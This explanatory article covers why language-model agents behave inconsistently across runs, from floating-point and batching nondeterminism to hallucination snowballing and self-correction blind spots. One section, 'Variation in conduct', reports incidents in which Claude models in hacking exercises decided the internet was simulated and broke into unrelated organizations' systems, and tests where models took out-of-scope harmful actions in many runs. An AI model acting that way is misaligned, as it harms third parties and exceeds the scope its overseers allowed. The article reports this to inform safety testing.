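A computer stores a floating-point number with a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model computes its scores using a huge number of long sums, and adding the terms in a different order can change the last digits of a score.

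*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that graphics processors (GPUs) are mostly not to blame for changing the order of calculations. Many people blamed them because a GPU runs many calculations in parallel, and these might finish in a different order each time. But multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same result, and the operations that do depend on finishing order hardly ever occur when a language model generates text.

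The post instead traces the differences to batching. A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. In a large batch, each processor core can work through whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and add the partial results afterward. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at the time. The server would return exactly the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but users can't control what other people send.

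Thinking Machines Lab removed this source of variation by rewriting the three kinds of operation involved so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, built on that work. But according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the GPUs also affect the output, and small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning.

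Rounding changes the text only where tokens are nearly tied, but even rare near-ties can make long runs differ. If the risk were constant, a median first difference at token 56 would mean about a one in 80 chance of a mismatch at each token, and two runs would have almost no chance of matching for a thousand tokens. After the first mismatch, rounding hardly matters because the two runs are continuing different texts, just as they would if random sampling had picked different tokens.

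This helps explain why temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier, though users might expect it to. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 than at the suggested temperature in four of the six pairs of model and harness, and lower in none. With only ten passes each, the increases may be due to chance.

Temperature 0 also lowered one model's scores. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent, and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while the other two models' scores barely changed. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. Their experiment doesn't show why it helps this model and not the others, but always taking the most likely token also led to an error by GPT-3.5 in the question about the actress.

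### Stable scores from unstable runs

Some benchmarks give almost the same score every time, which seems hard to reconcile with agents that solve a third of their tasks only sometimes. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 258 scenarios in which a user sends pictures and asks the agent to do something with them, such as add an event from a poster to a calendar. They repeated the whole benchmark three times for two models, and the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 points for Kimi 2.6.

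Both findings can be true, because averaging hides the instability. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its score over N tasks is

√(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / N

The standard deviation of an agent's score is largest when every task is a coin flip. With 500 tasks, it is √(500 × 0.25) / 500, or 2.2 percentage points. Any two passes by this agent would disagree on about half of the tasks, but its score might look stable on a leaderboard because it would land between about 45.5% and 54.5% in 95% of passes.

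The same formula can be used to estimate how often runs disagree from the standard deviation of the score. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task i, two runs of that task disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so a standard deviation of 1 percentage point on 500 tasks implies that two passes disagree on about 50 of them. A stable score is therefore poor evidence about any single run, even though it is good evidence about the agent's average.

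If the outcome of every scenario were a coin flip, the score over 258 scenarios would have a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Ma and colleagues found lower values, which suggests that most of their scenarios have more predictable outcomes. Three repetitions are too few to be sure, because even with coin flips, they would agree as closely as GPT-5.4's did about one time in seven. Some of the variation also comes from the scoring, which Ma and colleagues do with another language model. When this judge scored the same trajectories three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Ma and colleagues use the scores to rank models that are many points apart, and the variation is small enough for that.

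*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) alongside the score. The ICC is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from differences between runs of the same task. In the paper's illustration, two agents both score 73%, but one has an ICC of 0.66 and the other 0.30. If each outcome is either right or wrong, the total variance is about 0.73 × 0.27, and the chance that two runs of the same task disagree is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 × (1 − ICC). This is about 13% for the first agent and 28% for the second.

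The ICC is harder to interpret when the scores differ. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.629. The researchers take the higher ICC as a sign that GPT-5 behaves more consistently. But by the same conversion, two runs of GPT-4o would disagree on about 9% of the questions and two runs of GPT-5 on about 18%. GPT-4o's outcomes were more repeatable because it almost always failed. The rate of disagreement is the more direct measure of whether a second run would end like the first.

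### Same tools, different arguments

Runs that reach the same result can still take different steps to get there. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 short office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times at temperature 1. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation had to start with the model.

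For each pair of runs, Yagubyan first compared the order in which the agent called its tools. He counted the edits needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. This score averaged 0.87. He then compared the arguments, which are the details the agent passes to a tool, such as a name or a date. At each step, he divided the number of argument values the two calls shared by the number of distinct values across both. This score averaged 0.69.

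Agents seem to vary less in which tools they call than in the arguments they pass. The size of the gap means little, though, because the argument score is stricter. Two lists of two tools that agree on one tool score 0.5, but two calls with two arguments each that agree on one argument score only 0.33. The argument score also treats "Alice" and "alice" as different values, and it is 0 for any step where the two runs call different tools.

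Variation in tools predicted failure in these tasks, but variation in arguments didn't. Agents were correct 90.2% of the time where the order of tools was most consistent, compared with 61.2% where it was least consistent. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, which counted a run as wrong if it skipped a required tool. Variation in arguments can still matter in other tasks. In the two-bucket example, every run calls the same delete tool, and the bucket name determines whether it clears test data or destroys customer data.

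Argument consistency fell from 0.72 to 0.52 when requests left room for interpretation, such as a request for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, as one would expect if much of the variation consists of guesses about things the user didn't specify. This effect was clearer than the differences between models, which could have been due to chance. Yagubyan reports that 60% of first differences came in the first two steps, but even the hardest tasks took only about three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps where a first difference could occur.

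Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied a search task that allows more variation in the sequence of actions. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, at temperature 0.7, by searching for documents and reading them. Ten runs on the same question followed an average of 2.3 different sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, compared with only 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

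When the ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences, 82 to 87% of the answers were correct, depending on the model. With four or more sequences, 41 to 65% were correct. Much of this gap reflects difficulty, because hard questions cause both more varied runs and more mistakes. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and correctness vanished for Claude, which was consistent and correct on most questions, and weakened for the other models.

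Repeated runs can also agree on a wrong answer. Of Claude's errors, 61% came on questions where its runs were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's. As models become more consistent, a second run may repeat a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

### Variation in conduct

Runs can also differ in whether the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models attacked real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, the test environment shut down the target assigned to an unreleased research model. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that this internet was a sealed replica, and broke into the systems of unrelated organizations. Later it recognized the name of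 a real company, declared the company out of scope, and stopped the attack.

Anthropic resampled that trajectory from the point where the model recognized that its target was real, and let each continuation run for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the continuations, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck. Reading only that run could mislead someone into thinking that the model stops once it sees that its target is real.

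The model might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about 43% of runs would have stopped within 100 actions. If instead the model tends to keep ignoring the company's name after ignoring it once, most runs might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

The model's later behavior depended on its belief that the internet was a replica, and that belief was partly a matter of chance. When Anthropic replayed the stretch in which the model tested its surroundings, the model concluded that they were simulated in 75% of replays. Anthropic also resampled from the later point with a sentence inserted at the start of the model's reasoning. The model always backed off when the sentence stated that the situation was real, and never did when it stated that the internet was simulated. A neutral sentence raised the rate of backing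 off from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting text may have had some effect, but far too little to explain a difference between 0% and 100%.

To compare models, Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as tests. One was a hacking exercise that a model could solve only by going beyond its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of the real incidents, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which was true in these tests, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to the real world.

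With rates like these, a single test run is close to useless as a safety check. A model that misbehaves in 30% of runs will look harmless in 70% of single-run tests, but in only about 3% of ten-run tests. Rarer misconduct is much harder to catch. A model that takes a harmful action in one run out of a thousand would pass a ten-run test 99% of the time, but would be expected to take that action about ten times in 10,000 runs.

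## Why do later steps build on an early guess?

Models often build on their own wrong statements, including some that they reject when someone asks about them separately. Nothing in an agent's loop forces the model to accept its earlier guess. It could question the sentence about bucket-a just as it might question a claim in a user's message.

### Hallucination snowballing

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) proposed that some hallucinations occur because the model has already given a wrong answer and then makes up facts that fit it. The usual explanation at the time was that the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

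"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and it always was. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The third listed 12 flights and asked whether a traveller could use them to get from one city to another, which was never possible. Each question takes several steps to work out, but GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.4%. A model does only a fixed amount of computation before each token, so an answer in the first token is close to a guess on questions like these. ChatGPT got 39.9% of them right and GPT-4 got 16.6%.

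The models then justified their wrong answers. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. Zhang and colleagues took false claims like this one and asked the same model about them in a new conversation, for instance whether 13 divides 9,677. ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. A model that rejected every claim would score 100% on this test, so the figures may overstate what the models knew.

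The models ran at temperature 0, and temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar results. Asking the models to think step by step before answering helped much more, eliminating the errors about senators and cutting the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Today's reasoning models work this way by default, so the original questions are mostly of historical interest. But when GPT-4 still went wrong after thinking step by step, its reasoning contained snowballed claims about 95% of the time.

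Later work suggests that models can't always supply the correct fact themselves. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers from three models, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the right one, and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and when the researchers asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases. The first mistake did affect what followed, but the models had little correct knowledge of these obscure facts for it to override.

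Other errors look more like the guess about the buckets, where the model gave the alternative a substantial probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that in 16 to 47% of hallucinations, depending on the model, the right answer still had a probability of at least 0.2 when the model committed to a wrong one. This share was higher in larger models, perhaps because fewer of their errors come from missing knowledge.

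### Mistaking an action for evidence

Zhang and colleagues suspected that models snowball because training teaches them to write text consistent with what came before. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues had already worked out a mathematical version of this idea in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

A language model learns from text by people who often knew things that the text doesn't show. If an engineer writes "The staging bucket is bucket-a", she has probably checked, so her sentence is good evidence that it is. A model trained on such text learns to treat such sentences as evidence. When the model samples the same sentence itself, nobody has checked, but the sentence looks the same in the context. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting error a self-delusion, in which the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

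In the simplest example, one box contains a prize and another a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from the expert's choices but never sees what the expert knew. When it has to choose, it picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it contains the prize.

The error comes from conditioning on an action when the model should treat it as an intervention. In the bucket example, let θ be the bucket that really is staging, s the sentence "The staging bucket is bucket-a", and o whatever the agent observes next. The two ways of updating are

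conditioning: P(θ | s, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(s | θ) · P(o | θ, s)

intervening: P(θ | do(s), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, s)

The symbol ∝ means that one calculates the right-hand side for each bucket, then scales the results to add up to 1. The notation do(s) means that s was set without knowledge of θ, as when a sampler picks a token. Setting s this way leaves out P(s | θ), the probability that an informed author would write the sentence if θ were the staging bucket.

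Suppose the model starts with a 60% probability that bucket-a is staging, and informed authors name the right bucket 98% of the time. Conditioning on the sentence that calls bucket-a staging, as if an informed author had written it, raises the probability to (0.6 × 0.98) / (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02), or about 99%. Intervening, which treats the sentence as the model's own guess, leaves the probability at 60% because the guess adds no evidence. The agent then lists the files in bucket-a and finds what look like customer records. If such files are ten times as likely in the live bucket as in the staging one, the probability that bucket-a is staging falls to about 88% with conditioning and 13% with intervening.

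| What the context contains | Conditioning on the sentence | Treating it as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The request and the sentence | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| The request, the sentence and the file list | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The agent should conclude from the file list that it has the wrong bucket. If it counts its own guess as evidence, it stays 88% sure that the bucket is the right one and may go ahead with the deletion.

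Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler choosing among five slot machines by imitating an expert who picks the best one 60% of the time. The gambler settled on a wrong machine in two of three simulations where it conditioned on its own earlier choices. When it treated those choices as interventions instead, it mostly played the best machine by the end of all three simulations. So few simulations only illustrate the effect, but they show that feedback from the world doesn't always correct it.

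The hidden variable can also be something about the author, such as an intention. A model that has wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a number is prime may go on to offer a factorization, as a person who believed that answer would. In a new conversation without that answer, the model has no such author to imitate. This would explain how GPT-4 could defend a factorization in one conversation and reject it in another.

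Conditioning and intervening give the same result when the context already reveals the hidden fact. If the agent has read a label marking bucket-b as staging, its own statement of that fact should add no evidence under either method. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect the delusion to be negligible in many tasks where observations are informative. The delusion matters most when an agent guesses something it hasn't looked up.

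Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues argue in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) that a larger model trained on the same text would still have the problem, because even a perfect prediction of what experts write treats their actions as informed. They trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the whole code, but the model could learn only ten of the settings because the other five changed from game to game. It still expected its own attempts to succeed as the experts' had. Training a model on its own outputs can help.

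Training the padlock model on its own attempts, including the failures, reduced the gap between its predictions and the true chance of success from 1.39 to 0.18, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. Its rate of finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had mainly learned to expect failure. Developers train current agents heavily on their own attempts, which should weaken the delusion. But the padlock model was tiny, and the result doesn't show how much delusion remains in a large model.

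### Does a model's own answer make it more confident?

An experiment on chat models comes closer to measuring this. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". In some versions, the second prompt also included advice attributed to a fictional model.

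When the second prompt included no advice, it contained no new information about the city. In that case, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden, but when the answer was visible, the model was overconfident by 21 percentage points on average and never changed its answer. Across all versions, with and without advice, it changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible.

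The model had sampled the first answer from its own probabilities, so seeing that answer should not have made it more certain of the latitude. Ortega and colleagues' account predicts this increase in certainty. The result doesn't prove their explanation, because a model could also have learned to stand by its answers in conversation for other reasons.

A model can abandon an earlier answer when the question makes the mistake obvious. In another test, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even and showed it the wrong number as its previous answer. It switched 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. The guess about the buckets is harder to abandon, because the model can't discover the mistake by rereading the user's request.

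How a model processes earlier text may also affect whether it builds on an early guess. Sadi and colleagues compared two families of models trained on the same data. Pythia models, like most current language models, use attention to look up earlier text, while Mamba models compress it into a running state. The researchers gave both families passages containing a false statement, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital. In the longer passages, Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters repeated the falsehood at least 94.6% of the time, compared with 29 to 76% for Mamba models of similar size. The difference remained for facts that both models had learned. However, the researchers told the models to answer only from the passage, so Pythia was also following instructions better.

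Reasoning models have more room to reconsider an early guess, but they may use it to defend the guess instead. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles and traced how wrong beliefs formed in the first steps of their reasoning. The models questioned the wrong belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts, but gave it up by the end in only 7.5%. They often invented evidence for it, even after working out a correct alternative.

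### Uncertainty disappears before the error does

In the bucket example, the entropy is high at the guess but close to zero at the delete command. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found a similar fall within single false phrases. They used responses from Llama 2 and Mistral models in which annotators had marked the hallucinated words, and checked how well the entropy at each token separated hallucinated tokens from the rest. They measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was close to 0.8 for the first token of a hallucinated phrase but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens, even though the phrase was still false.

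Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tries to measure what remains after the entropy has fallen. He has a stronger reference model, O, read the same text as the model under test, M. For each candidate token x, their disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

This is positive when M gives x a higher probability than O does. Averaged over the tokens that M might sample, δ equals the KL divergence between the two models. Its average square splits into two parts:

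E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias and the second part risk. The split holds for any random quantity, so it only describes disagreement, and only an experiment can show whether either part causes errors.

Suppose the context in the bucket example contains a subtle clue, and the stronger model gives bucket-a a probability of 0.1 and bucket-b 0.9. Then δ is ln(0.6 / 0.1), or 1.79, for bucket-a and ln(0.4 / 0.9), or −0.81, for bucket-b. The average, weighted by the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, is 0.75, which gives a squared bias of 0.56. The variance is 1.63, about three quarters of the sum of the two.

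Before the draw, the agent could pick either bucket. After it picks bucket-a, the disagreement on that choice is 1.79, and later draws can't average it out because they all build on the same sentence. This is what Chakrabarti means by his claim that sampling turns variance into a fixed bias. M can't calculate any of this from its own probabilities, because δ depends on what the stronger model would have written.

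To see what happens after a real fabrication, he had four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters write long factual answers. Claude searched the web for evidence for each claim, and he counted unsupported claims as fabrications. At the start of the first fabrication, the entropy and both parts of the disagreement rose sharply. The entropy lost half of its rise within one token, while the disagreement with the reference model, Qwen3-14B, took about 3 to 5 tokens.

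Those extra tokens are a weak explanation for errors much later in a run. When Chakrabarti used DeepSeek-V3, an unrelated model, as the reference, half of the rise in disagreement disappeared within 0.8 to 2.7 tokens. Even with the original reference, the disagreement soon settled near its earlier level. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of δ was 0.75 before the fabrication and settled at 0.82 afterward, while the entropy rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

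In Snel and Oh's data, the median hallucinated phrase was about six to eight tokens long, so the raised disagreement may last little longer than the false phrase. An agent's delete command may come hundreds of tokens after the guess. By then, the simplest link between the guess and the command is the sentence stating the guess, which is still in the context.

### Larger models make fewer errors but decline more

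In Chakrabarti's data, larger models made fewer unsupported claims at every stage of an answer, but their error rate rose more steeply, relative to its starting level, as the answer went on. This is a narrower finding than the claim that opens his abstract, that bigger language models are less reliable. The table shows his results on LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from the rates he reports.

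| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 97% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

At the end of its answer, the largest model was right more often than the smallest one was at the start. The relative rise exaggerates the trend, because the same increase looks larger when the starting rate is low. In percentage points, the rise was greatest for the 4-billion-parameter model. Measured as a change in log-odds, which Chakrabarti's statistical model estimates, the rise was 0.40 for the two smallest sizes and 1.00 for the 4-billion model. It showed no clear trend from there up to 14 billion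 parameters, and reached 1.14 at 32 billion.

Accuracy can also decline within an answer for reasons other than snowballing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that the accuracy of GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They attribute most of this to the model running out of facts it recalls reliably. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model covered two parts of a person's life than when it covered one at the same length. A larger model's accuracy might fall further just because it starts with facts it recalls very reliably.

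### Does one false claim cause the next?

In Chakrabarti's data, a claim that came right after a fabrication was 1.28 times as likely to be false for the smallest Qwen3 model and 2.85 times as likely for the one with 8 billion parameters. Part of this reflects the topic, because a model that knows little about an obscure person will make several false claims in a row even if none of them causes another.

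To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti looked only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. The ratios fell to between 1.08 and 1.71. At 8 billion parameters, 29% of claims were false after a supported claim and 50% after a fabrication. Even this comparison doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty, because an answer might cover a politician's famous career and then her little-known childhood. The false claims would cluster in the second part even if none of them led to another.

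The effect also appears without random sampling, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In Chakrabarti's smaller test at temperature 0, with 32 prompts, the ratios were between 1.43 and 2.14.

Chakrabarti's best evidence for a causal effect comes from an intervention. When the reference model strongly preferred a token that the tested model underrated, he adjusted the tested model's probabilities for a couple of tokens. This reduced the variance of δ without changing its average, and it removed 35 to 74% of fabrications in the rest of the answer across six models from three families. In Qwen3-8B, the share of unsupported claims fell from 34.6% to 12.8%.

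The remedy needs the stronger model at every step, and an operator who has that model could often just use it for the task. So Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what a practical method might achieve. He also chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and most models had only about 20 answers to test.

Reducing the variance is also hard to separate from borrowing the stronger model's knowledge. The adjustment lowers the probability of tokens that the tested model rates far above the reference, and many false claims probably begin with such tokens. Chakrabarti points out that it equally discards tokens whose disagreement is unusually favorable, so it doesn't simply copy the reference. Still, the stronger model's probabilities determine which tokens it suppresses. In the bucket example, the adjustment would do nothing, because with only two candidates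 the probabilities can't change without changing the average of δ. The agent would need a third option, such as checking the labels.

In another version, Chakrabarti adjusted only the tokens between two consecutive fabrications, which prevented 21 to 60% of the second fabrications. But he had selected cases in which the second claim was false, so any change that made the model write a different claim would have prevented some of them. For Qwen3-8B, the adjustment prevented 33 to 39%. In that model's answers with both fabricated and supported claims, half of the claims after a fabrication were supported without any adjustment.

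All of these experiments used factual answers in English, with the models' reasoning turned off. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the largest in the intervention had 14 billion. None of the models could use tools, so they couldn't look anything up or receive an observation that contradicted an earlier claim. The results make it plausible that an agent's guesses lead to further errors, but the same ratios may not apply to agents.

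Zhao and colleagues tested the causal question more directly by changing a true fact in a biography's first sentence, such as the subject's date of birth, to a false one. When GPT-4o continued from the altered sentence, its later sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original. Little in a biography depends on the exact day someone was born, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the work on snowballing. When GPT-4 said that a prime number wasn't prime, its explanation had to contain a factor, and any factor it gave would be false. An agent's delete command depends on the name of the staging bucket in the same way.

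## Why do models miss their own false premises?

GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues asked about them in a new conversation. But the new conversation also removed the wrong answer, changed the question, and made the user the source of the claim, so the result doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Later experiments kept the error and the surrounding text the same and changed only the speaker.

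### The same error from two speakers

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave language models questions along with wrong answers. In one version, the wrong answer was in the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. In the other, the same words were in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. The easiest questions were ones like 1 + 1, with "The answer is 3" as the error. The test also included school-level word problems with a mistake inserted by GPT-4.1, and longer mathematical solutions with mistakes that language models had made themselves.

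The table shows how often 14 open models that don't reason before answering still arrived at the right answer.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Longer solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

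1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

This measure is 0 if it makes no difference who states the error and 1 if the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The average was 64.5%, a relative gap rather than a difference in percentage points. Models varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Mistral Small recovered from 4.2%.

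Appending the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also worked, though less well.

Part of the gap may arise simply because a model's reply looks complete after "The answer is 3", so the likeliest next step is to stop, as the model does in Tsui's example. When the error comes from a user instead, the model has to write a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Adding "Wait" would help whichever of these explains the gap, because a reply can't sensibly end there. Every question in the benchmark came with an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

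### One claim under five labels

A harness labels every message in an agent's context with its source, such as the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether this label affects how readily a model calls a claim wrong.

The researchers let a model work on a problem and inserted a false claim among its thoughts, for example that 5 × 16 = 96. The model then continued for two turns, and they kept only the tasks on which it left the claim uncorrected. Next, they asked it to audit its reasoning and explicitly identify and correct any wrong result. In the baseline condition, they added nothing else. In the other four, they first repeated the claim, byte for byte, as a user message, as a user message beginning with "Wait", as the output of a calculator tool, or as an entry in a memory block. Each combination of model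 and subject had 30 cases. Another language model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

The table shows how often it did in seven of the twelve combinations. The last four columns show the baseline plus the increases that Chen and colleagues report.

| Model and subject | Own thought only | User, with "Wait" | User | Tool | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 57% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
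| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 60% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 40% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 60% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), arithmetic | 53% | 57% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), arithmetic | 77% | 83% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In ten of the twelve combinations, at least one label produced a statistically significant rise, and the best label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Picking the best of four labels after the fact inflates these figures slightly, but most of the rises are far too large for that to matter. Adding "Wait" to a plain user message had no further effect here, perhaps because the request for an audit already prompted the model to look again.

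Repeating a claim might help a model catch an error just by drawing attention to it. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-72B by repeating the claim as another of the model's own thoughts. The model identified the error in 23% of cases, compared with 70% when the claim appeared as a memory entry. With wrappers that named no source, the rate was 33% for plain brackets and 40% for a meaningless pair of tags. Chen and colleagues attribute the 30-point gap between those tags and the memory entry to the role label. However, a system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" reached only 30%, so the word itself seems to account for much of the effect.

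The results also depend on the audit's phrasing. With one of five phrasings, the memory entry raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate only from 33% to 40%.

Reasoning models generally had a much higher baseline for identifying the error than the open models that don't reason, so a label had less room to help. DeepSeek-R1 identified the error in all 57 of its trials, under every label. Reasoning was no guarantee, as Qwen3-30B shows. Tsui likewise found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies. Most current agents reason before they act, so the largest effects in both papers probably overstate the problem for them.

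### Naming an error without needing to

A model can also ignore a false claim and work out the right answer anyway. With only the audit request, Qwen2.5-72B identified the error in 17% of cases but gave the right final answer in 77%. Llama-3.3-70B never identified the error but gave the right final answer in 70% of cases. Relabelling the claim changed the share of right final answers by −13 to +17 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

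Llama identified the error far more often with the memory entry than with the tool result (87% of cases against 3%), but its final answers were right less often (57% against 87%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that states a replacement value sometimes commits to another wrong one, whereas a model that recalculates without stating one first isn't tied to it.

This seems to conflict with Tsui's results, in which an error in the model's own reply usually did lead to a wrong final answer. The likely reason is that Tsui didn't ask the models to check anything, while Chen and colleagues asked all of theirs to. If so, asking a model to look again is often enough for it to recover the answer, and the label mainly affects whether it also points out what was wrong.

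It helps if an agent points out an error it notices. If it silently recalculates, the false sentence stays in the context with nothing to contradict it, and a later step may read it as a fact. But a model can still be influenced by an error it has identified. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested models on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24. Even when models had correctly judged a draft solution to be wrong, their new attempts generally followed its structure. The Nemotron models were a partial exception, and in favourable cases did better than they had without any draft.

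### Missing ability or learned habit?

A model may leave its own error uncorrected because it can't recognize the error, or because it has learned to check other people's statements but not its own. Fixing the first problem requires a more capable model or more information. Fixing the second might require only different training, or one extra word.

The first evidence that models miss their own false premises out of habit comes from their training data. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it on example conversations, in which the assistant usually gives a polished answer. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "Hold on", in several widely used collections. The median example had none in the collections for ordinary assistants, while the medians in two large collections of reasoning text were 30 and 170. A model trained on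 the ordinary collections has seen many replies that correct a user but very few that correct themselves. Chen and colleagues similarly attribute their results to training, which they think rewards a model for responding to outside messages but gives it little practice in responding to its own thoughts.

Tsui tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, almost none of them mathematical. The model's average blind spot fell by 76%. On the word problems, its accuracy after its own error rose from 2% to 36%, while its accuracy after a user's error fell from 65% to 56%. Both changes narrowed the gap, but the rise accounted for most of the narrowing.

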